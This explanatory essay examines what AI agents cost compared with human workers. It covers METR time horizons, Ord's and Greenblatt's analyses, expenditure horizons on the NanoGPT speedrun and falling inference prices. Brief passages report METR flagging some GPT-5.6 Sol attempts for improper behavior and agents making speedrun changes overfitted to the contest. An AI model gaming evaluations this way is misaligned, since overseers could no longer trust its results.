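Bad work can get past a reviewer, and all of it will get through if the employer skips review. In GDPval, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. That is about 1.8% of all its outputs. If a firm used the work without checking it and each of these mistakes cost $20,000, the average loss would be $366 per task, slightly more than the $361 it would have paid the professional. Patwardhan and colleagues leave such losses out of their savings estimates, but they also leave out the mistakes that professionals make.

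### Current quality on real work

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and later models do better work. Epoch AI has tested some of them on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Unlike most benchmark tasks, these require a model to gather the context for itself (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% against the standard Epoch sets for employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and that none of the six models covered fully met the standard on any task.

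If Epoch accepted only work that met its standard, *p* would be zero and the cost per accepted result would be infinite, however cheap the tokens were. But an employee can often repair a draft. A run costs 3% of what the employee would cost for the whole job, and a check costs 24%, so the agent saves money if repairs take less than 73% of the time the whole job would have taken. The scores don't measure repair time, and the missing 18% could be the hardest part of the work. Epoch would still need the employee, perhaps for fewer hours, and a lower token price would do little to reduce those hours.

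## What agents cost per hour of human work

Estimates of what it costs to have an agent do an hour of human work differ by a factor of about a hundred, even when they use test results from the same group, METR. An hour of human work here means work that would take a person an hour, however long the agent takes. Ord's 2025 essay put OpenAI's o3 at about $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, while the 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data implies about $3.60 for frontier agents. A software engineer costs about $120. If Ord's figure is right, employers would have to wait for prices to fall before replacing engineers with o3, whereas the reanalysis implies that frontier agents are already cheap when they first become able to do the work.

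### Ord's reading of METR's chart

Ord wanted to know whether the newest agents cost more per hour of human work than earlier ones. He defined the hourly cost as:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the 50% horizon / length of that horizon

An agent with a two-hour horizon that spends $20 on a two-hour task costs $10 an hour.

Ord first asked METR for its spending data, but METR warned him that the totals would not settle the question. METR tries to find the best a model can do, so it lets agents run until more spending stops helping, and sometimes far past that. Its total spending on a model can therefore be many times what the result required.

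Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows the horizon each model reaches at each level of spending per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. Twice the money buys twice as many hours from an engineer, so the engineer's costs form a straight line with a slope of 1. Every other constant hourly cost is a parallel line, with lower costs further to the left.

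For each model, Ord found the cheapest of these lines that touches the model's curve. He called the point where they touch the sweet spot, because the hourly cost is lowest there. Beyond it, doubling the spending less than doubles the horizon. He also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. There, 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by 1%, and doubling the horizon at that rate would take about a thousand times the money. Ord says the threshold of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

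| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Any task length | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 |

Multiplying these rates by the length of the task gives GPT-5 a budget of about $10 per task at 45 minutes and $240 at two hours, so spending 24 times as much extended the horizon less than threefold. Across the models on the chart, longer horizons tended to go with higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord concluded that METR's trend is partly due to growth in spending that can't continue, so he expects the delay to grow.

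Ord also noted weaknesses in this evidence. OpenAI's models looked far more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's, which puzzled him. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from the price of o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower, so he advised against relying on the finding that these models cost as much as people. The chart covered only a few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or fit a trend line. When a reader pointed out that the data were narrow, he replied that they were enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

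A later chart, in METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, counts tokens instead of dollars, which removes the problem with prices. Ord saw the same correlation there, with a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest. But the report warns that comparing token use between models can mislead, because METR ran them through different software. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used more tokens per action than earlier models partly because the interface METR used had no option to generate several responses at once.

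Epoch AI objects instead that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available at its release. The analysis therefore can't show how much cheaper the same work becomes later. This objection bears on how long a parity lag would last, but not on whether there is one.

### Longer tasks or more money per hour

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, distinguishes two reasons why agents' bills have gone up. Agents now complete larger tasks, for which a person would also charge more. They may also use more computation on a given task, which raises their cost relative to a person's. Only the second increase brings agents closer to being too expensive to use.

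Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $4, about 3% of what the engineer would cost. If its successor does an eight-hour task for $32, the ratio is still about 3%, because the engineer would also cost eight times as much. If the successor instead costs $32 to do a one-hour task more reliably, the ratio rises to 27%, and another eightfold increase would make the agent twice as expensive as the engineer.

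Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does, and then much faster as the task approaches the limit of the agent's ability. He thinks a better model mainly extends the proportional part. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with some exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it. METR (2026) cites some evidence that fits his view. In AISI's tests, newer models improved mainly by doing more tasks, and doing them more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens.

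Ord replied that the early part of METR's curves is even better for agents than Greenblatt assumed. By eye, some horizons grow as the fifth power of spending or faster, so doubling the budget makes the horizon at least 32 times longer. But he also pointed out that o1 outperformed both o3 and GPT-5 when given few tokens, so newer models are not better at every budget.

Ord added that even when a newer model does better at every budget, its saturation point can cost more per hour. He said the same of the sweet spot, but that is impossible. A model that reaches a longer horizon at every budget also has a lower hourly cost at every budget, so its lowest hourly cost must be lower too. A more expensive saturation point doesn't harm buyers, who can stop earlier and still get more than the old model offered. It is a problem for forecasters, because METR's published horizons come from the expensive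 end of the curve.

Greenblatt's main criticism, which Ord accepted, was of the curves themselves. METR ran each agent once with a large budget, then calculated how it would have scored if stopped earlier, counting every unfinished run as a failure. This probably understates how well agents would do at low budgets if METR asked them to economize. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein said that the group tells recent models their token limit, which was about 8 million. An agent that knows it has 8 million tokens has little reason to finish within 1 million, and GPT-5 often held back its answer until the budget was nearly gone. METR now says in its note that stopping one run early gives the same result as separate runs at different budgets only if the agent's expectations don't affect how it works.

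### What successful runs cost

The 2026 reanalysis used METR's records of individual runs instead of the curves. The records give the tokens used, whether the agent succeeded and what a person would cost on the same task. For each model, the reanalysis took the successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's 50% horizon, multiplied the tokens in each run by a price and divided the result by the human cost. The median ratio was roughly 3% for frontier models at the time. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

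The reanalysis also tested whether progress had depended on spending more relative to people. It calculated how often an agent would both succeed and stay within a cap, set as a fraction of the human cost:

P(success within the cap) = P(success) × P(cost is under the cap, given success)

An agent's affordable horizon is the longest task on which this probability is at least 50%. The caps ranged from a quarter of the human cost down to 1/32, which is $3.75 an hour for an engineer who costs $120 an hour. From 2024 onward, affordable horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was tight, loose or absent. With a threshold of 80% instead of 50%, they doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. Some models never met the tightest caps, but enough recent models met them to show a trend.

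This is close to a direct test of Greenblatt's distinction. If agents had improved mainly by spending more per hour of human work, a fixed cap would have slowed or stopped the trend. The cap also limits what the buyer pays for failures. At least half of the attempts succeed at the affordable horizon, so if the buyer stops every run at 1/32 of the human cost, each success costs on average at most 1/16 of the human cost, or $7.50 per hour of human work, excluding the cost of checking the work.

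Other evidence from METR is consistent with this. Its original paper on time horizons assumed a salary of $143.61 an hour and found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would. In the AXRP interview, Rein estimated that even runs on METR's longer tasks were at least ten times cheaper than a person. He did not have exact costs, partly because caching complicates them, and said cost had not been a major concern for METR because models were so much cheaper than people.

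In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher, describes the same pattern more generally. He writes that, broadly, agents either do a task for less than a person would charge or can't do it at all, with few tasks in between. An agent solves many problems cheaply, then reaches a point where spending more helps very little. If that is right, few kinds of work will ever have a parity lag, because an agent that can do the work at all will usually do it cheaply.

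### Why Ord's division gives a higher figure

Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing a budget by the agent's time horizon, but the budget has to cover tasks much longer than the horizon. METR fits a curve to results on tasks of every length, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Successes on long tasks raise the whole curve, which lengthens the horizon. If the budget is too small for those tasks, the agent fails some it could otherwise complete, and the measured horizon shrinks.

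In an invented example, an agent's successful runs always cost $5 per hour of human work. A tester gives it equal numbers of tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and it succeeds on 67%, 50%, 33% and 20% of them, respectively. The fitted horizon is two hours, and a successful run on a two-hour task costs $10. The table shows the results when the tester counts every over-budget run as a failure.

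| Budget per task | Longest task it covers | Fitted horizon | Budget divided by horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | $7 an hour |
| $20 | 4 hours | 1.8 hours | $11 an hour |
| $40 | 8 hours | 2.0 hours | $20 an hour |

The agent costs $5 per hour of human work. It needs a $40 budget to reach its full two-hour horizon, because succeeding at a task that takes a human eight hours costs that much. Dividing $40 by two hours gives $20 an hour, four times the true rate. The agent also seems to have diminishing returns, since quadrupling the budget lengthens its horizon by only about a third, even though its cost per hour is constant.

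The same thing happens in METR's data. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. But by Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Above $10, most of the growth in its horizon comes from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's hourly cost is in effect the price of a four-hour task divided by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

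The reanalysis applied a simplified version of Ord's method to several models, using the budget at which each reached 95% of its full horizon. This gave hourly costs of $5 to $59. The median cost of successful runs near the horizon was 9 to 64 times lower, depending on the model. Because the size of the overestimate varies so much between models, it could hide or create a trend in hourly cost as well as making the costs look too high.

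Even before that correction, the highest of these hourly costs was less than half the engineer's $120, while Ord had put o3 at $350. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the reanalysis used updated data and a different cutoff. But it also replaced an estimate based on o1, which Ord had suspected was too high, with market prices for o3 and GPT-5. His evidence for a rising trend came largely from those two models.

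Ord's division does account for the money a buyer loses on failures, which the cost of successful runs leaves out. Suppose the invented agent has a $40 budget for each task and spends all of it whenever it fails. On two-hour tasks, where it averages one failure per success, each success would cost $10 plus $40 for the failure. That comes to $25 per hour of human work, more than Ord's method gives. A buyer who knew that the task would take a person two hours could set the budget at $10 and pay $10 an hour. The agent's real cost therefore depends on how well the buyer can judge the size of a job in advance.

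Counting failed runs raises GPT-5's cost, but not enough to change the conclusion. If half of the runs failed and each failure cost the full $10, a success on a 1.5-hour task would cost about $11, or $7.50 per hour of human work. Including failed runs in the reanalysis raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but hardly changed it for most other models.

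Ord commented on drafts of the reanalysis. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he wrote in February that he would not be surprised if the horizons in METR's trend kept growing partly because of higher spending on inference. He worries that costs will become too high and that a test that ignores cost might not reveal this. The capped horizons do take cost into account, though, and they grew as fast as the uncapped ones.

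### How far to trust the 3%

The successful runs may come from unusually cheap tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. The 3% figure doesn't measure what it would cost an agent to do the tasks it always fails. The reanalysis acknowledges this but reports that costs also stayed well below human costs at the 80% horizon, where agents complete most of the tasks. The objection applies less to the capped horizons, because a task that an agent can't do cheaply counts against the agent.

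METR's token limits also keep expensive successes out of the data. At an average price of $10 per million tokens, a limit of 8 million tokens caps each run at $80, or about 8% of what an engineer would cost for an eight-hour task. An agent that needed $500 to finish such a task would count as a failure. The low ratios on long tasks are therefore partly a result of how METR ran the tests. But METR's published horizons come from the same limited runs, so extending their trend projects what agents can do fairly cheaply. Higher limits could only lengthen the horizons. When METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest limit it had used up to then, it found only modest gains beyond 5 million.

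The prices in the reanalysis are approximate too. METR's public data give only a total token count for each run, so the reanalysis multiplied that total by the plain average of the model's input and output prices. This would understate the cost of a run that was all output, but by less than a factor of two. It can overstate the cost of other runs by much more. The 100-step run on Claude Fable 5.2 costs $4.99 with caching, but the average price would put it at $183, because nearly all of its tokens are cached input. The reanalysis compared its estimates with METR's exact costs for a few tasks and found them reasonable, so an error that large is unlikely to be typical. Still, more accurate accounting is more likely to lower the 3% than to raise it much.

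The human cost in the ratio is a bigger problem, because METR times contractors new to a project rather than established employees. In its original paper, METR had both groups work on a handful of real issues from its own software, and the employees who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times faster. If an agent costs 3% of what a contractor would, it costs 15% to 54% of what a maintainer would at the same hourly rate.

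Passing METR's automatic tests is also easier than satisfying an employer. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that had passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. If an employer had to pay for two passing changes to get one acceptable one, the agent's cost relative to a maintainer's would double again, to between 30% and 108%. This estimate combines two results pessimistically, and one result comes from a very small sample. But it shows that an agent that costs 3% as much as a human on METR's tasks could cost about as much as an experienced employee.

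These corrections make the cost ratio higher but don't by themselves make it grow over time. If newer agents are at the same disadvantage against experienced staff as older ones, a ratio that stays flat when agents are compared with contractors will also stay flat when they are compared with employees.

It is harder to tell whether the ratio has stayed flat for the newest models, which came out after the reanalysis, because their horizons are too uncertain to divide by. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts it had flagged for improper behavior as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. By Ord's definition, the model's hourly cost could differ by a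 factor of 24 depending on the scoring rule.

METR's research notes up to the end of November 2026 list no newer analysis of costs across its main set of tasks. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) compares spending on agents and people, but on open-ended optimization, where more work can always bring some improvement. Rein expects very long tasks to become expensive eventually, as models get better at using large amounts of computation. The ratio has a long way to rise, though. If it doubled every year, it would take about five years to go from 3% to 100%, and less than two from 30%, the most favorable result of the two corrections for experienced staff.

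### The wage on the other side of the ratio

The 3% figure also depends on the $120 wage. Tokens cost the same whoever the agent replaces, so the agent's hourly cost of $3.60 is a larger share of a lower wage. The next table shows the cost ratio at several wages and the success rate the agent needs to break even, assuming each check costs 24% of the human price, as in GDPval.

| Hourly wage | Cost ratio of a run | Success rate needed, with checking |
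|---|---|---|
| $120 | 3% | 27% |
| $60 | 6% | 30% |
| $20 | 18% | 42% |
| $7.25 (US federal minimum) | 50% | 74% |
| $3.60 | 100% | Cannot save money |

The required success rate is similar in the first few rows because checking costs far more than the tokens. At low wages, tokens become the larger expense. At wages below about $4.70 an hour, running an agent and checking its output would cost more than the worker, even if the agent never failed. Someone who works full time at $3.60 an hour earns about $7,500 a year, and many people in poorer countries earn less.

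The comparison is only fair if the cheaper worker can do the same job in the same time. If a programmer earns $20 an hour but takes three times as long as METR's contractors, work that takes a contractor one hour costs $60, and the agent costs 6% as much instead of 18%. Very few people earning $3.60 an hour could do METR's tasks. The relevant comparison for these tasks is with programmers in countries with lower salaries, and if they earn $20 an hour, an agent would still cost less than a fifth as much per run.

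The $3.60 figure also doesn't apply to every kind of work. In GDPval, GPT-5's runs cost 76 cents each, or 11 cents per hour of human work. Those tasks mostly required a document or similar product, while METR's agents write and test code over many steps. At 11 cents an hour, tokens would cost little even compared with very low wages, and almost the whole cost of using the agent would be checking its work. A low-paid job that needed long agent runs would be more likely to have a parity lag than either engineering or GDPval's office work.

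## When further spending on an agent buys less than hiring a person

An agent that fixes a bug can stop once the program passes its tests, so a successful run has one cost to compare with a person's. An agent that tries to make a program faster has no such stopping point, because there is nearly always something left to improve. The employer has to decide how much to spend looking for improvements, so the comparison with a person requires a curve of results against spending rather than a single cost.

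Agents' performance tends to rise quickly with spending and then flatten, while people start slowly and keep improving. METR (2026) finds this pattern in two earlier tests of AI research work, RE-Bench and PaperBench. An agent can therefore be much cheaper than a person for the first $1,000 of work but much more expensive for the tenth $1,000.

### Measuring a curve

METR's expenditure horizon is "the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than AIs". If an agent reaches the result s_A(x) by spending x dollars, and a person reaches s_H(x) with the same money, it is the largest x for which:

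s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Spending includes wages, tokens and any computing needed for experiments.

A July 2026 note by METR compares the expenditure horizon with the measures that testers use more often. The most common is the score at fixed spending, where every agent gets the same budget. It works well if the curves of score against spending have flattened by that point, but otherwise the ranking can depend on the budget. Testers can also fix the score and compare what each agent spends to reach it. This tracks falling prices well, but it gives no figure for an agent that never reaches the score. The expenditure horizon compares the agent's whole curve with a person's. It has no finite value if the agent does better at every budget, and it is unstable if the two curves run almost parallel.

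A sensible buyer would switch to a person before the horizon. At the horizon, the agent and the person have achieved the same total, but the agent is already improving less with each additional dollar, so the last few dollars would have bought more from the person. The buyer saves the most by switching when the next dollar would buy the same improvement from either.

### Why an agent's returns run out

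Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. A share λ of the possible improvements is within the agent's reach. The agent finds these at a rate r_A per dollar, while a person finds improvements of every kind at a slower rate r_H. After spending x_A on the agent and x_H on the person, the share still to be found is:

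λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and the agent can find 20 of them. Let r_A be 0.2 and r_H be 0.01, both per $1,000. (These figures are invented.) For $5,000, the agent finds 13 improvements and a person finds 5. The expenditure horizon is about $22,000, where each finds just under 20. For $50,000, a person finds 39 and the agent still finds 20.

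The buyer should switch to hiring a person after spending $7,800 on the agent. By then the agent has found 16 improvements, which would have cost $17,200 in human work, so the saving is $9,400. With another $7,800, it would find only 3 more.

Halving the agent's price in this example raises the saving to about $14,100 but raises the horizon only from $22,000 to $22,300. Doubling the number of improvements the agent can find raises the horizon to $51,000. When an agent's curve flattens completely, the expenditure horizon mostly measures capability, even though its unit is dollars. This result holds because the model assumes a sharp boundary between the improvements the agent can find and those it can't. If more computation kept turning up a few harder improvements, a lower price would extend the horizon further.

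### METR's training-speed experiment

METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate how much human work this progress took, METR interviewed two of the leading contributors. They had spent about 142 hours on six records that together cut the training time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low on the six records with known hours. After correcting for this, METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded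 to $2,500. Each 1% had taken about the same effort as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line.

METR then ran six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.8. Each started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and could use 32 H100 chips. METR spent up to $10,000 per run, over five days, on model calls and chip time. Training times vary by chance, so METR repeated the training many times to check each improvement the agents reported.

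GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, which gives them a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5% (a little over a second) and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 was next, with a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have produced a 4% speedup.

METR recalculated the two best horizons using a lower and a higher human cost. Dividing each horizon by the human cost of a 1% speedup gives the speedup the agent had reached at that point, so the results also give points on the agents' curves.

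| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 gained 0.92% for its first $2,300 and almost nothing for the next $7,100. (The $14,400 for Opus 4.8 is more than METR's limit for a run, so it presumably assumes that the agent would have found nothing more.)

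These points also limit how much Opus 4.8 could have saved a buyer. At any spending above $120, the average return was less than 1% per $1,000, so each dollar replaced less than $2.50 of human work on average. Until spending passed $3,300, the total result was worth no more than $3,300. Together, these limits put the largest possible saving at about $2,000.

Cheaper tokens would have made little difference to the horizons. Experiments on the chips accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so the tokens in a $10,000 run cost roughly $1,000 to $3,000. METR thinks the agents used the chips inefficiently but doubts that cheaper runs would change the horizons much. Even if Opus 4.8 had achieved its 1.5% speedup at no cost, its horizon would have been only $3,750, the amount people would charge for the same speedup.

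### How uncertain the horizons are

The human cost is the least reliable number in the experiment, and METR thinks it is probably too low. One contributor reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, on top of the hours he gave for particular records. That adds about 28 hours to each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours that the six records in the estimate took on average. If other contributors did as much background work, a 1% improvement would cost around $5,000 and the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be about $7,000. METR also left out what the contributors paid for chips, but that was only $3,000 to $4,000 per person across all their records.

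Other choices made the agents look better than they were. METR asked the contest's maintainer which of the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 he would accept. He would have accepted about 70% of them, but these produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves Opus 4.8 with a speedup of about 0.9%, equivalent to $2,250 of human work, from a run that cost about $10,000. The maintainer rejected changes too closely fitted to the contest, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

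METR ran each model only once at this scale, so luck may have affected the differences between them. The starting program also included some improvements that AI had found earlier, which left fewer for the agents to find. METR recommends testing several hard problems, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on this one.

The models tested are also old by now. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the experiment left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps for similar performance, which would make a run cheaper without extending the horizon much. Opus 5 also scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, where Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. That is better evidence of a longer horizon, although these are games and not training programs.

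### Whether newer models gain more from larger budgets

If newer models keep improving with more spending before they level off, expenditure horizons should grow. The best evidence comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who gave different generations of models much larger token budgets than usual. They ran three generations each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also included earlier results from two hacking tests of an overlapping group of models. On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model got feedback on whether each answer was right.

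The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the top of the usual range to the study's limit. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Study's limit, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
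| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Scores on TerminalBench appear to rise little only because its usual budget was already close to the limit. Each doubling of the budget raised them nearly as much as it did on FrontierMath. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, most of the extra money would have been wasted. The gains also varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems.

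Newer models gained more from extra tokens on some of the tests. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 leveled off early, while most of the later models were still improving at 10 million tokens. AISI found a similar effect in hacking. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

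Newer models improved more by solving additional tasks than by saving tokens. In the apple-picking model, that corresponds to a taller robot, the change that extends the expenditure horizon most. But McFadyen and colleagues did not measure human curves, so their study can't show whether agents are catching up with people at large budgets.

The scoring probably makes large budgets look more useful than they would be to an employer. An attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model couldn't identify which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, resubmitting added 25 points when the model got feedback on whether its answer was right, and 9 points without that feedback. An employer without an answer key would have to pay someone to provide the feedback or pick out the correct answer.

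### What a longer horizon would mean for human work

With a longer expenditure horizon, agents can usually do more of the early work on a problem, so an employer needs fewer human hours to reach the same result. So far the horizons are short. METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000, and the longest horizon it found is just over 1% of that.

The horizon can also grow when agents haven't improved. In METR's recalculation, raising the human cost of 1% from $2,500 to $10,000 more than quadrupled the horizon of Opus 4.8. Higher wages or a shortage of good ideas would also lengthen the horizon.

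Even a long horizon would not show that employers could do without people. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, each new agent gives a one-time jump in progress, after which people carry on at the same proportional rate as before. Any budget beyond the switching point goes entirely to people. The agent could replace them completely only if its curve stayed above the human curve at every budget. The horizon would then have no finite value, and buyers would go back to comparing the cost of each further 1%, much as they do on tasks with a definite end. This change could come suddenly, because a small improvement in an agent whose curve is almost parallel to the human one can move the switching point very far out or remove it. Extending a trend in horizons is therefore a poor way to predict the date of full replacement.

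METR's experiment also leaves out people working with agents, which is how most researchers use them. Agents with a small horizon when working alone could still have a large effect on a research team. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some evidence of this, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the assessment as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

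Much other work has no score that an agent can check after every change. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful. If an employer can't use anything the agent produces, the expenditure horizon is zero at any token price.

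## How fast the price of a given capability falls

The length of a parity lag depends on the starting cost ratio and on how fast the price of the ability falls. If the ratio starts at R and the price falls by a factor of F every year:

lag in years = log R / log F

The tenfold gap in the bookkeeping example closed in one year because the price fell tenfold a year. If the price fell 40% a year, it would take about four and a half years. Researchers have published estimates close to both rates, and one as high as 900-fold a year. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers measured different things.

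### Following the cheapest model that reaches a score

A fixed-capability price is the lowest price a buyer can pay for a given level of performance. To measure how fast it falls, researchers choose a benchmark and a score, sort the models that reach that score by release date, and keep each one that costs less than all the earlier ones. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price over time. The slope gives the average factor by which the price falls in a year.

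Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) applied this method to six benchmarks. One series tracks the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Cheapest model so far | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
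| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line shows the price falling 40-fold a year, although the first and last prices alone give about 27-fold. A buyer would have seen the price fall more than 100-fold in the six months to May 2024 and then hardly move for the next seven months, rather than fall steadily at either rate.

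Across all the benchmarks and scores, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The slowest decline was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a coding test, over 18 months. The fastest was for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, and it rests on only four prices over seven months. In that time the price per million tokens fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 60-fold, and the 900-fold figure comes from extending the fitted line to a full year. The data end in February 2025, so these estimates are now old, and they exclude reasoning models.

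### Price per token and price per result

Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they generate far more tokens than other models, so comparing token prices would be misleading. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, while a newer one costs $2 per million but uses 10,000. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the answer costs two cents instead of one.

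An index of token prices can also rise sharply while the cost of a given capability falls. Epoch AI reports that o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only 5 million that December. The cost fell about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, the price of each token must have risen nearly threefold.

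The simplest price histories don't hold performance fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million tokens in 2020, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in 2025. That 600-fold fall averages only about fourfold a year, but the later model is also much more capable. The average price companies pay per token is even harder to interpret. American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September, down 41% from the peak in March, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). But over the last month or so of that period, the share of use going to frontier models fell from 53% to 45%. Some of the saving therefore probably came from switching to weaker models, which an employer can do only if those models are good enough.

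### The cost of a whole benchmark run

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by calculating what it costs to run a whole benchmark. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025 and come from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices.

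Instead of fixing one score, they used models with many different scores and adjusted for the differences:

log(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y/(1 − Y)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger improvement than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ shows how the cost changes over time for models with the same score. If time is measured in years, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

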